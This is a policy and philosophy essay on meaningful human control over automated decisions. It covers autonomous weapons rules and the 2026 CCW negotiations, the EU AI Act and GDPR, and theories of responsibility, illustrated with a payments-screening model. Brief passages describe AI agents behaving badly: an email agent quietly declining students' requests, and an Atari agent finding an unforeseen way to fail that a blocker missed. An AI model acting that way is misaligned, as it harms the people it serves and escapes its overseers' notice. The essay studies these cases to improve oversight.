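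The directive also sorts weapons by what the operator does. If the operator selects the targets, the weapon is semi-autonomous, even if software found and ranked them. If the weapon selects and engages targets itself but an operator can stop it, it is autonomous but supervised. Senior officials must normally review an autonomous weapon before development and again before the armed forces field it, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need. Supervised weapons that defend bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks are exempt.

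Adding an approval button can therefore move a weapon into the category with lighter review. The directive still requires appropriate judgment, training and a clear interface for semi-autonomous weapons, but it sets no minimum time for considering a target. A system whose operators approve everything in a few seconds could receive less review than one that fires unless an attentive supervisor stops it.

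### What the UN experts agreed

In 2023 the CCW's members asked the expert group to draw up elements of a possible instrument by consensus, without deciding whether it would be binding. The group's draft of December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) (LAWS are lethal autonomous weapons systems), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The word "meaningful" did not appear. States were to achieve this control through measures such as these:

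- a human assessment of the legal obligations, within a responsible chain of command;
- limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements;
- a bar on the system significantly changing its own mission parameters without a person;
- a way to deactivate the weapon in time, or a mechanism by which it disables itself.

The draft also asked states to prevent and reduce automation bias "as much as possible". Most of these measures come before the attack, so a person who sets the perimeter and time limit may satisfy them without seeing any individual target.

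The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of one day's debate at the final session, records two competing positions on what a person must still be able to do once the weapon is running. The Dutch chair suggested that people may exercise control directly or indirectly, "provided they determine" from the anticipated effects that the use will be lawful. Ireland wanted people to remain able to act on their judgment throughout the weapon's operation.

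Suppose a commander activates a weapon at six in the morning over a road used only by military vehicles, and a column of refugees turns onto it at eight. Under the chair's wording, the judgment made at six might be enough. Pakistan objected that a state could meet the requirement by making a good-faith determination beforehand, regardless of whether it could restrain the weapon afterwards. Norway noted that the existing duty of constant care requires commanders to reassess when circumstances change.

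Singapore replied that Ireland's version seemed to demand constant control, which it thought impossible in air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds. Norway disagreed with that reading and said people need to be able to act on a judgment whenever the law requires them to make one. Norway's view answers Singapore's objection fairly well, since crews can switch off an air-defence gun when a friendly aircraft is due. It works less well for a weapon that has lost contact with its operators, because nobody can recall it when the refugees appear.

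Israel disliked the phrase "human judgment and control" because it suggested continuous supervision. It argued that people can also exercise judgment through design, mission planning and activation. The chair had already reversed the phrase to "control and human judgment", which Israel welcomed. Pakistan thought the new order could be read to mean that a machine might do the controlling. Norway called it a major concession but would accept it if the surrounding paragraphs kept the human role.

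The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026. The chair presented it a week later and described a requirement for control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the law applicable in armed conflict, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Before the adoption, Türkiye stated for the record that it understood this wording to create no new legal standard and not to require constant direct control, according to another United Nations transcript. The subtitle of the EJIL: Talk! blog post *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), "Consensus Without Agreement?", fits this outcome.

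The definition matters as much as the requirement. The December draft defines an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. On the last day, the chair stated that the definition depends on a system's capability, not its purpose. By that reading, Patriot would be covered even in the mode where it waits for approval, because it can also fire by itself. The chair added that a weapon may fall outside the definition if personnel have picked out a specific group of targets, such as one formation, but not if they have only named a class of objects to search for.

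The definition probably leaves out Lavender and Maven because they only recommend targets. If so, the rule the experts spent three years drafting would not cover the systems with the longest record of alleged rubber-stamping.

### The review conference of November 2026

The CCW's 128 parties met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the experts' text. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked them to move toward a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Global Issues, *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for 'killer robots'*, 2026).

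Three timetables show how far the ambition fell.

| Proposal | Time for the work | Intended result |
|---|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, October | 25 days in 2027 | A draft protocol, which would be binding |
| The Peruvian committee chair, October | 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028 | A draft protocol |
| Adopted on 21 November | 2027 and 2028 | An instrument whose legal force is undecided |

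*Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) and *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) report proposals for negotiating a treaty on AI weapons. According to the legal news service Jurist, the outcome is that the expert group will draft provisions for two more years and then recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The parties must agree by consensus, so any one of them can still block a treaty.

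Around 100 countries wanted binding rules on a short timetable, which the United States, Russia and Israel opposed, according to a Reuters report in The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026). The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 supporters, though Jurist describes these as states "supporting or open to negotiating" a treaty, which is a weaker commitment. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that support for the experts' text as a starting point grew from 42 states in September 2025 to more than 70 a year later.

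The opponents did not reject human control itself. Russia told the preparatory meeting that human control helps ensure compliance with the law, but that each state should choose the forms and methods of that control. It saw no convincing case for new restrictions. The United States favoured voluntary norms. But if each state may define control for itself, one army could count a three-second veto window as human control while another did not. Austria warned of such a patchwork of national interpretations.

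The Swiss president of the conference called the result a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks, while a diplomat from a country that wanted a treaty told Reuters it was "disappointing but could have been much worse". The diplomat's description seems more accurate. States now have an agreed text and a deadline, but they had much of that text before the conference began, and they postponed the question that divided them.

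### The Red Cross position

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a binding treaty and regretted that the conference did not agree to negotiate one. Its delegate told the experts in September that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly.

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) accepts the draft as a basis for negotiation and proposes two additions: a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and a rule limiting other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars.

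The ICRC has three reasons for the first rule. A weapon that attacks people would struggle to recognise someone who is wounded or surrendering. Police might adopt it, although human rights law allows them to use force only as a last resort. And armed groups or criminals could acquire it.

The second rule deals with targets whose status, unlike a tank's, can change. An army might use a civilian bus to carry soldiers in the morning, which makes it a lawful target, and return it to carrying civilians by the afternoon. A weapon launched against the bus in the morning could hit it after that change.

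This would remove one important source of error, but not misidentification. Patriot's operators in 2003 believed they were shooting at missiles, which are military by nature. A rule about permitted targets helps only when the system has identified the target correctly, so the ICRC also wants to keep the draft's requirements on realistic testing and predictable, reliable performance.

### Whether a binding rule would help

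Supporters of a binding rule argue that the law of war requires judgments about particular circumstances. Whether an attack is proportionate depends on who is nearby at that moment and how much the target matters, and a general setting chosen in advance cannot cover every case. A treaty would also address the race for speed, because each side could more safely pause to check targets if its enemy had to do the same.

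Their other main argument, as Panama's delegate put it, is that human control is necessary to determine who is legally responsible when an attack breaks the law. Commanders can be criminally liable for subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent them. But that rule doesn't cover a program's misclassification, because a program is not a subordinate and its error is not a crime. If no person intended to attack a civilian, a prosecutor may have nobody to charge.

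The first argument against requiring human approval is speed, and Singapore's example is hard to answer. Suppose an air-defence system prepares 100 interceptions, 98 against real missiles and two against friendly aircraft. An operator who must approve each one saves one of the aircraft but runs out of time on ten of the missiles, which get through.

A human check can also reduce accuracy even when there is enough time. Russia maintains that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians, and people are not always the better judges. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier blocked far more dangerous commands than the paid testers did. Shell commands are a poor stand-in for military targets, but the result gives reason to doubt the assumption that adding an approver makes a system safer. On this view, states should judge a weapon by its tested results and hold commanders responsible for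 where and how they use it. Israel similarly wanted the UN text to focus on the legal outcome and leave the decision-making process open.

Testing and command responsibility are less dependable than this argument needs them to be. Patriot crews still fired on simulated friendly aircraft when tests departed from the script, and an enemy will deliberately act in ways the script did not cover. Measuring a rare error also takes a great many trials. The US military disciplined nobody for the Tornado shootdown even though people were at the controls, which counts against both sides of the debate.

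The argument that human approval takes too long is strong for interceptors but weak for most other attacks, since wrongly refusing a strike on a fixed building usually only delays it. A binding rule could exempt close defence against projectiles and require informed approval for other uses, which would sacrifice little of the speed that opponents of such a rule have good reason to defend. Verification remains unsolved. Inspectors can count missiles, but a weapon that waits for approval may differ from one that doesn't by only a line of software.

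### American bills and a supplier's limits

Directive 3000.09 is Pentagon policy, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. That matters more as the military reorganises around autonomous weapons, with an Autonomous Warfare Command now planned.

Some members of Congress want the law to require human involvement. Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act, introduced in March 2026, would bar the Pentagon from using autonomous weapons to kill without human authorisation. H.R. 9729, the House bill from July, lists "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop". The "or" matters because oversight alone could be enough, and an operator who watches a countdown and could cancel it is arguably providing oversight. The proposed five-second minimum would lengthen the countdown but would not settle whether watching it counts as oversight.

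Congress has been more exact about nuclear weapons. The defence act for fiscal year 2025 includes a policy statement that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use them. Letting an action proceed by not cancelling it is not a positive action, so adding the words "positive action" to the House bill would close the gap there.

A supplier can also limit how its models are used. In early 2026 the Pentagon insisted on using Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop two exclusions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets with no human involved. He did not oppose partly autonomous weapons, accepted that fully autonomous ones might eventually be needed for national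 defence, and offered to work with the Pentagon to make them reliable.

The Pentagon answered that the military, under laws made by elected officials, should decide how to use its tools. This argument has some merit, since few people would want a company to set a country's defence policy through its terms of service. But a supplier also knows where its product fails, and manufacturers of other equipment routinely state the conditions in which their products are unsafe.

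On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued. A federal judge in California blocked the measures in March, and in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation under another law.

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. The terms it published bar the military from using its models to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each shot, so the clause adds little to what the directive already requires, and it could restrict less if the directive is weakened.

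Anthropic's exclusion is firmer but covers only weapons that leave people out altogether, so it would not have kept Claude out of a system like Maven, where a person approves the strike. The company's limit, the UN definition and the directive's review process all focus on whether a human step exists, while the evidence from Gaza and Iran is about how people carried out that step.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

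The EU's AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. For civilian systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or decide on public benefits, Article 14 goes further than the weapons texts in describing what the overseer must be able to do. The provider has to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, they must be able to:

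- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The organisation using the system must assign the oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

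These duties do not apply yet. The Act originally set a start date of 2 August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but in 2026 the European Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as machinery and lifts, the new date is 2 August 2028.

Even then, Article 14 would probably not apply to the finance manager's company. Checking a firm's outgoing invoices is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and the entry on credit scoring expressly excludes fraud detection. The article would apply if a public authority used the same design to stop benefit payments, with a caseworker in the manager's place.

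Version A gives the caseworker the required power to disregard the output. For the oversight to be effective, the caseworker also needs the claimant's file, time to read it and permission to disagree with the model often.

Version B's cancel button is available for three seconds, which would help only a caseworker who already knew the case. The authority would have to rely on the word "reverse" and argue that the caseworker can release the money later, which is the only argument it would have for Version C.

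The argument is reasonable for an invoice, but it fails for a claimant who misses the rent and is evicted, because releasing the payment doesn't give them back their home. Article 14 doesn't prohibit management by exception, or acting first and reporting afterwards. Whether B or C can comply depends largely on whether a person can undo the harm, and courts have yet to rule on how broadly to interpret "reverse".

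In all three versions, the designer has to choose in advance what happens when someone presses the stop button. If the caseworker halts the monitoring model, payments may go out unchecked. That could be the safe state for benefits, where the main danger is wrongly stopping a payment, but not for a company under attack by fraudsters, which might want the whole queue held until a person has looked at it.

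Awareness of automation bias is the weakest of the duties. A provider could try to meet it with a warning on the screen or an hour of training, but in Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft experiment, people with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to switch to the AI's advice. An authority would have much better evidence of effective oversight if it planted known errors and recorded how many its caseworkers caught, but the Act does not require this. The Act's most demanding rule covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

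Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which already applies, generally gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if the effects are legal or similarly serious. The EU's data protection authorities have advised that token human involvement does not exempt a decision from this rule, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be the automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. By that reasoning, if caseworkers approve nearly every stop the model prepares, a court could find that the model made the decision before the caseworker saw it.

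## Who is deciding: tests and answers

The court in the SCHUFA case had to work out whether a score had already determined the decision before the lender looked at it. Philosophers who study control approach such questions by imagining that someone's reasons had been different and asking whether the outcome would have changed.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, use this idea to give the phrase "meaningful human control" enough content for engineers to design for it. They propose two conditions:

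- **Tracking.** The system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. If those reasons or facts were different, it would behave differently.
- **Tracing.** At least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do, and also understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

Both conditions adapt a theory of responsibility that John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published in 1998. In their view, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with agoraphobia may see good reason to go outside and help a stranger but be unable to, because the phobia does not respond to reasons. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons, but through a process that someone else installed. By contrast, a person who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin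 has chosen that method and is still responsible for the decision.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process through which people act. A machine's good record does not prove that it tracks the right thing. They give the example of an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but had learned to detect snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs. A payments model could similarly learn to flag Friday afternoons if past frauds happened to occur then, and it would perform well until a fraud occurred at another time.

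The tracking condition does not specify whose reasons count. They could be the operator's, the designer's or the legislature's. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, follow the philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp in holding that a system should track the considerations that actually count for or against an action, even if the person in charge acts on different ones. By that standard, a harm forecast is better than an intervention forecast, because an intervention forecast also copies the finance manager's bad habits.

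Meeting both conditions does not make a system good. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has it under meaningful human control and is therefore to blame.

### An intervener who acts first

Fischer and Ravizza ask how an action came about, and do not require that the person could have done something else. The reason comes from a thought experiment in Frankfurt's *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969). Black wants Jones to do a certain thing, and will force him to decide on it and do it if he sees that Jones is about to decide otherwise. Black can tell in advance because Jones's face always twitches before one of the two choices. Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, so Black never steps in.

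Jones could not have done otherwise, but Frankfurt holds him fully responsible, because Black played no part in what he did. Frankfurt adds that a machine could take Black's place. The automatic ground collision system in a fighter aircraft is such a machine. A pilot who pulls up in time has made that decision, even though the system would otherwise have pulled up a moment later.

In version C of the payments system, the machine acts before the manager does. Another of Frankfurt's examples fits this better. A man decides to do something, then receives a threat to make him do the same thing. The threat terrifies him so much that he forgets his decision and acts out of fear. Frankfurt holds him responsible for the decision but not for the action, which the decision didn't cause. Similarly, a manager might decide over breakfast to stop the €40,000 payment, then arrive to find that the model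 has already stopped it, so the manager's decision isn't why the payment stopped.

Version B puts the manager in Black's position. The model acts, and the manager stands by to cancel if it does something unwelcome. By Frankfurt's reasoning, someone who stands by has not produced the action. But a person with a duty to watch can be responsible for allowing something, as a lifeguard is for ignoring a drowning swimmer. That responsibility depends on having a real chance to intervene. With only three seconds to cancel, the manager has less of a chance than Black, who is an excellent judge of what Jones is about to do and always gets his way.

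Frankfurt's critics argue that Jones does have an alternative, because he could have avoided producing the sign that Black watches for. *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* calls this the "flicker of freedom" response. A device that waits for a muscle to start moving leaves its user this alternative, but a forecast based on payment data does not, because it needs no sign from the manager.

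Alvarez argues in *Actions, Thought-Experiments and the 'Principle of Alternate Possibilities'* that Frankfurt's story is incoherent, because nothing could cause a person to perform an action that they cannot avoid performing. If Alvarez is right, a movement that Black forced on Jones would not be Jones's action. By the same reasoning, a stop that the system carries out unprompted is not the manager's action, even if it exactly matches the manager's wishes, though the manager may still have authorised it.

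### Can a correct prediction replace a choice?

People often let others choose for them. An assistant who knows a manager well declines invitations on the manager's behalf, and doctors treat unconscious patients according to what the patients would probably want. If a model predicts the manager's choices better than the assistant does, it seems odd to accept the assistant's guess and reject the model's. When the prediction is correct, the manager also gets the outcome they would have chosen.

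However, a model can predict most choices correctly without responding to the person's reasons. Suppose it flags 100 payments. The manager would stop 98 of them because of something in the data. For the other two, the supplier phoned the manager that morning to confirm the new account, so the manager would let the payment through. An assistant might have taken the call and known this, but the model has only the data. If it stops all 100 payments, it is 98% accurate but wrong every time the manager has a reason that is missing from the data.

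Making a choice can also change what a person wants. The practitioners Shankar and colleagues watched changed their criteria as they graded, so a prediction made beforehand could have been wrong about their final criteria. Someone who has made a choice can also explain it. If the supplier asks why the company stopped the payment, the manager in version C can only explain why the model might have predicted that the manager would stop it.

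When a system acts on a prediction, it can still be carrying out a choice the person made earlier. Suppose the manager knows that the model is wrong about twice in every hundred stops, and tells it to stop any payment it expects the manager to stop. Like the person who tosses a coin, the manager has chosen a method and must answer for the results, but has never considered this supplier. Relying on the prediction is easiest to defend when nobody can ask the person in time, as with the unconscious patient. It is harder to defend at nine in the morning if the bank will not send the payment until five, because there is time to ask the manager.

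### Four answers

Suppose the stop was a mistake. The supplier had changed banks, the money came late, and the supplier could not pay its staff. Who decided to stop the payment?

The obvious answer is that the overseer, here the manager, decides. The manager had the authority to prevent the stop, had accepted the job of using it, and knew more about the supplier than anyone else involved. Letting something happen can be a choice, and overseers who were never held responsible for staying silent would have less reason to pay attention. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that operators have a duty to check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do. A manager who knew about the three-second window and accepted it has little reason to complain about it later.

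The people who set the threshold, the window and the default also have a claim to be the ones deciding. They had weeks to think and could test the system, and they determined which payments the manager would see, for how long, and what would happen if the manager did not respond. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite the philosopher Frances Kamm on a case in which a captain orders a man called Jim to choose one prisoner to be shot, or else all of them will be. Kamm traces responsibility for the death to the captain, who created the dilemma. The people who gave the manager three seconds to judge a payment likewise set the terms on which the manager had to act.

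It is also natural to say that the machine decided, because only the model examined the payment. The designers had never heard of this supplier, and the manager may have been on the phone. If the account number had been the old one, the model would have let the payment through. The usual objection, which The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* discusses, is that nobody can meaningfully punish a machine. That is a good reason not to hold the model responsible, but it doesn't show that someone else made the decision.

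Finally, perhaps no single party decided. The stop needed a vendor to build the model, a company to choose the settings and a manager to leave it alone, and the danger is that each will blame the others. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command already offers a way to assign responsibility among several people. Baum and colleagues add that several people can each be fully responsible for the same harm, because responsibility is not a fixed quantity to divide up.

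### Changing one fact at a time

We can test these answers by changing one fact and asking whether the outcome changes. Suppose the model puts the probability that the manager would stop the payment at 80%, and the company has told it to prepare a stop at 70% or above. The manager has no reason to think the new account is genuine. Now make each of these changes separately:

- **The manager's reasons.** The supplier told the manager about the new account yesterday, but the model has no record of the conversation.
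- **The threshold.** The company raises it from 70% to 90%.
- **The default on silence.** The company reverses it, so that silence now lets the stop take effect in version A and lets the payment go out in version B.

The table shows whether each change would alter what happens to the payment.

| What the manager does | Manager's reasons | Threshold | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A: checks the invoice, then approves the stop | Yes | Yes | No |
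| Version A: approves the stop out of habit | No | Yes | No |
| Version A: does not respond, so the payment goes out | No | No | Yes |
| Version B: is watching and knows this supplier's affairs | Yes | Yes | No |
| Version B: is away from the screen | No | Yes | Yes |
| Version C: receives a report | No, except by releasing the payment later | Yes | There is no window |

The manager's reasons affect the outcome in only two rows, one in version A and one in version B. The formal arrangement therefore does not determine whether the manager decided. A manager who approves out of habit in version A has less influence than one who watches closely in version B and already knows the answer. But version B will produce many more cases like the fifth row, because few managers know every supplier's affairs and watch the screen all day.

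Raising the threshold changes the outcome wherever the stop would have taken effect. This is strong evidence that the people who set the threshold made the decision, but it is not conclusive, because a power cut would also have changed the outcome and nobody would say that the electricity company decided. The people who set the threshold decided how much suspicion justifies a stop. They made no judgement about this supplier, so it would be misleading to say that they decided to stop this payment.

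When nobody responds, the default determines what happens. In the third row, the payment goes out even though the model expected the manager to stop it. That result reflects the judgement of whoever chose the default, perhaps months earlier, rather than the manager's or the model's.

Frankfurt's example shows where the test can mislead. If Jones had wanted something else, Black would have stepped in and the outcome would have been the same. The test therefore implies that Jones did not decide, even though he acted entirely for his own reasons. The same problem arises when two managers independently stop a payment that either could have stopped alone, because changing one manager's reasons would not change the outcome. So we also have to ask what actually led to the outcome.

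A company that plants errors can run part of this test on real overseers. Suppose two managers see the same 50 mistaken stops and 50 correct ones. The first refuses 40 of the mistaken stops (80%) and 5 of the correct ones (10%). The second refuses 10 of each (20%), so the second manager's refusals are unrelated to whether the stop is right. The company can see this only by comparing each manager's two refusal rates, because a log showing that the second manager disagreed with the model 20 times in 100 could look like independent judgement.

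### Moving the judgement earlier

An overseer who has too little time to judge each action can make the important judgements beforehand. Baum and colleagues develop this idea for AI agents and call it anticipatory oversight.

The main example is an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence, which runs to dozens of messages an hour. Each time the agent declines a meeting, the refusal is easy to justify because the slot is taken or the subject is minor. Over a week, though, most of the refusals go to students who want supervision, because students tend to write at short notice. The leader cares about supervising students and would object to this pattern, but would not notice it by checking the refusals one at a time.

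Baum and colleagues therefore want the person in charge to write a "normative agenda" before the agent starts. It sets out the agent's purpose, what it may and may not do, which values should guide it when no rule applies, and when it must hand a decision back. After the agent has worked for a while, the person looks for patterns in its record, revises the agenda and repeats the process. The finance manager might write that the system must never stop wages, must hold any payment whose bank details nobody has confirmed by telephone, and must ask about any payment above €10,000. A monthly review might then show that most of the payments it stopped by mistake were to small suppliers.

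The person who sets the agenda must answer for what happens under it, even without having done anything wrong. Baum and colleagues call this strict moral answerability. To answer is to explain and justify, which is different from taking the blame. They base the duty on the person's earlier opportunity to take precautions, so it holds even if nobody could have foreseen the particular harm. Who else must answer depends on what failed:

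| What went wrong | Who answers |
|---|---|
| The agenda left out something it should have covered | The person who set it, who may also be to blame |
| Nobody properly read the record of what the agent did | The same person |
| The agenda was sound, but the system could not represent it or did not follow it | The provider |
| Everyone did their part and harm still occurred | The person who set the agenda, without blame |

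Michael Santoro, a professor of management, makes a military case for early judgement in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute. Suppose intelligence links a threat to a white van, and soldiers see one. They have to rely on cues such as its movements and timing. Santoro argues that if those cues are systematic enough to guide a soldier, a model can use them too. If they are not, he argues, the soldier is relying on intuition under stress, which is a poor basis for killing someone. He thinks commanders should decide as a matter of policy, before the fighting starts, how to weigh a missed threat against a dead civilian. He wants operators to watch for signs that the whole system is failing instead of second-guessing each target.

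This argument is convincing about the trade-off between errors, because a soldier with a few seconds to decide is the wrong person to work it out. It is weaker on individual targets. Santoro rejects last-second overrides by operators who have no more information than the system, but some operators do have more. For example, a soldier may have heard over the radio that a doctor in the area drives a white van.

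**Unforeseen cases.** No agenda can cover everything. Santoro replies that if a situation is too new for a model trained on extensive data, a stressed operator is unlikely to do better. That may be true, but when neither can judge the situation, it is often sensible to wait, and a person may be better at recognising when to do so. Baum and colleagues propose revising the agenda as gaps appear. This works for declined meetings, but after an unforeseen strike, a revision comes too late for the people already killed. They also propose that the system hand unfamiliar cases to a person. The system must then recognise that a case is unfamiliar, which the Atari Blocker failed to do when the agent found a new way to die.

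**An illusion of control.** A written agenda, a schedule of reviews and a full log can look like oversight even if nobody uses them to change anything. Baum and colleagues admit this, and claim only that their requirements make empty oversight easier to detect. Comparing successive versions of the agenda would be one check. If the reviews turned up mistakes and the agenda never changed, the reviews were probably a formality. Baum and colleagues doubt that current agents can represent an agenda properly, show how their actions relate to it and take up revisions. They think organisations should postpone high-risk uses of agents until the systems can do all three.

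**Moral luck.** Two managers could write the same sensible agenda, but only one might face a case it doesn't cover. Blaming that manager more seems unfair, since both did the same thing. Baum and colleagues reply that both are equally answerable, and that blame depends on what each could reasonably have anticipated. In practice, though, only the manager who faced the case will face an inquiry, because people rarely demand explanations when nothing has gone wrong.

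### When nobody seems responsible

Moving judgement earlier partly responds to a problem that Matthias described in *The responsibility gap* (2004). The operator is normally responsible for a machine that works as the manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible for one that does not. A machine that keeps learning after delivery fits neither rule. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting half an hour on the 34th floor. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and nobody else controlled it.

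Matthias adds that people cannot supervise a machine that knows more than they do or works too fast for them. Superior knowledge and speed are also common reasons for building a pre-staged override. But he does not think society can give up such machines, so he wants morality and law to change.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, reaches the harsher conclusion that using robot weapons would be unethical, because neither the designers, the commander nor the machine could fairly take responsibility for a robot's war crime. He accepts that an army could insist on holding the commander responsible, but commanders would then sometimes have to answer for actions "over which they had no control" (quoted in Danaher, 2017, *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*).

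Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, reply that a person of high enough standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the weapon does. This would give victims someone to hold responsible and give that person a strong reason to refuse an unsafe weapon. It works only if the person really can refuse, because otherwise the army has merely chosen a scapegoat in advance.

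Another reply is that people can foresee a kind of harm without foreseeing each instance. Suppose the payments model wrongly stops 0.5% of 400 payments a day. Nobody can tell which suppliers will suffer, but the company can expect about two mistakes a day, or 40 in a month of 20 working days. Matthias dismisses such statistics because they do not guarantee that a machine will avoid any particular error. But a company that knows the rate and runs the system anyway has chosen to accept those mistakes and can fairly be asked to justify them. This reply is weaker when the system keeps changing after the company has measured its errors.

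*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that autonomous systems need not create a responsibility gap, and that such a gap is not necessarily a problem. Matthias himself notes that society already shares the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault, for example through insurance. Compensation may be enough for a late payment, but people who have lost a child in an airstrike usually want an explanation as well.

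A gap can also arise when everyone is competent. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commander's responsibility, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody has both the understanding and the sense of responsibility that tracing requires. In the payments company, the vendor's engineers may know that the model often misjudges small suppliers, while the manager who has to answer to those suppliers does not. Telling the manager would close much of this gap.

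### When the nearest person takes the blame

When responsibility for a decision is unclear, organisations often assign it to whoever was closest to the controls. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The person takes the blame for a technology they had limited control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

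At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Early headlines blamed human error, even though the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level. The operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also ignored recurring trouble with the filter that started the accident.

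Elish's other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. The stall became so extreme that the computer rejected the readings and silenced the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the warning came back. American news coverage focused on the pilots' failure to understand the situation. Airbus knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but those on this aircraft had not yet been replaced.

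The rules for certifying autopilots made it easier to blame the crew. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, whether or not people can reliably do so in that time. A decision window can make it easier to blame the manager in the same way. In version B, the log will show that the model worked as designed and that the manager did not cancel.

Blame sometimes falls on the manufacturer instead of the operator, as it did in the 1980s when a software error made a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 give patients massive overdoses. Elish points out that the technicians could not tell anything was wrong except from patients' reports of pain, and that the public heard about the accidents only after months of inquiry. This suggests that adding a veto button can expose an overseer to more blame even if it gives them little control, because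 investigators can then point to a moment when the overseer could have acted.

Operators do make serious mistakes. Elish accepts that the operators' actions at Three Mile Island made the accident worse, and that the Air France pilots had enough information to recover. An operator with poor instruments can still be at fault, but investigators should ask how much the operator could have known and changed in the time available. They should ask the same about the people who designed the instruments.

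Anticipatory oversight could create a new crumple zone. If the finance manager signs an agenda that is mostly the vendor's default settings, the manager becomes the person who "set the rules" and must answer for all of them. Baum and colleagues would have the provider answer for failures of the system itself. They also distinguish answering for a failure from being blamed for it, but an angry supplier or a newspaper may not make that distinction. The company could better protect the manager by recording, before the system starts, who chose the threshold, the window and the default, what error rates they expected, and whether the manager had the power to change any of these settings.
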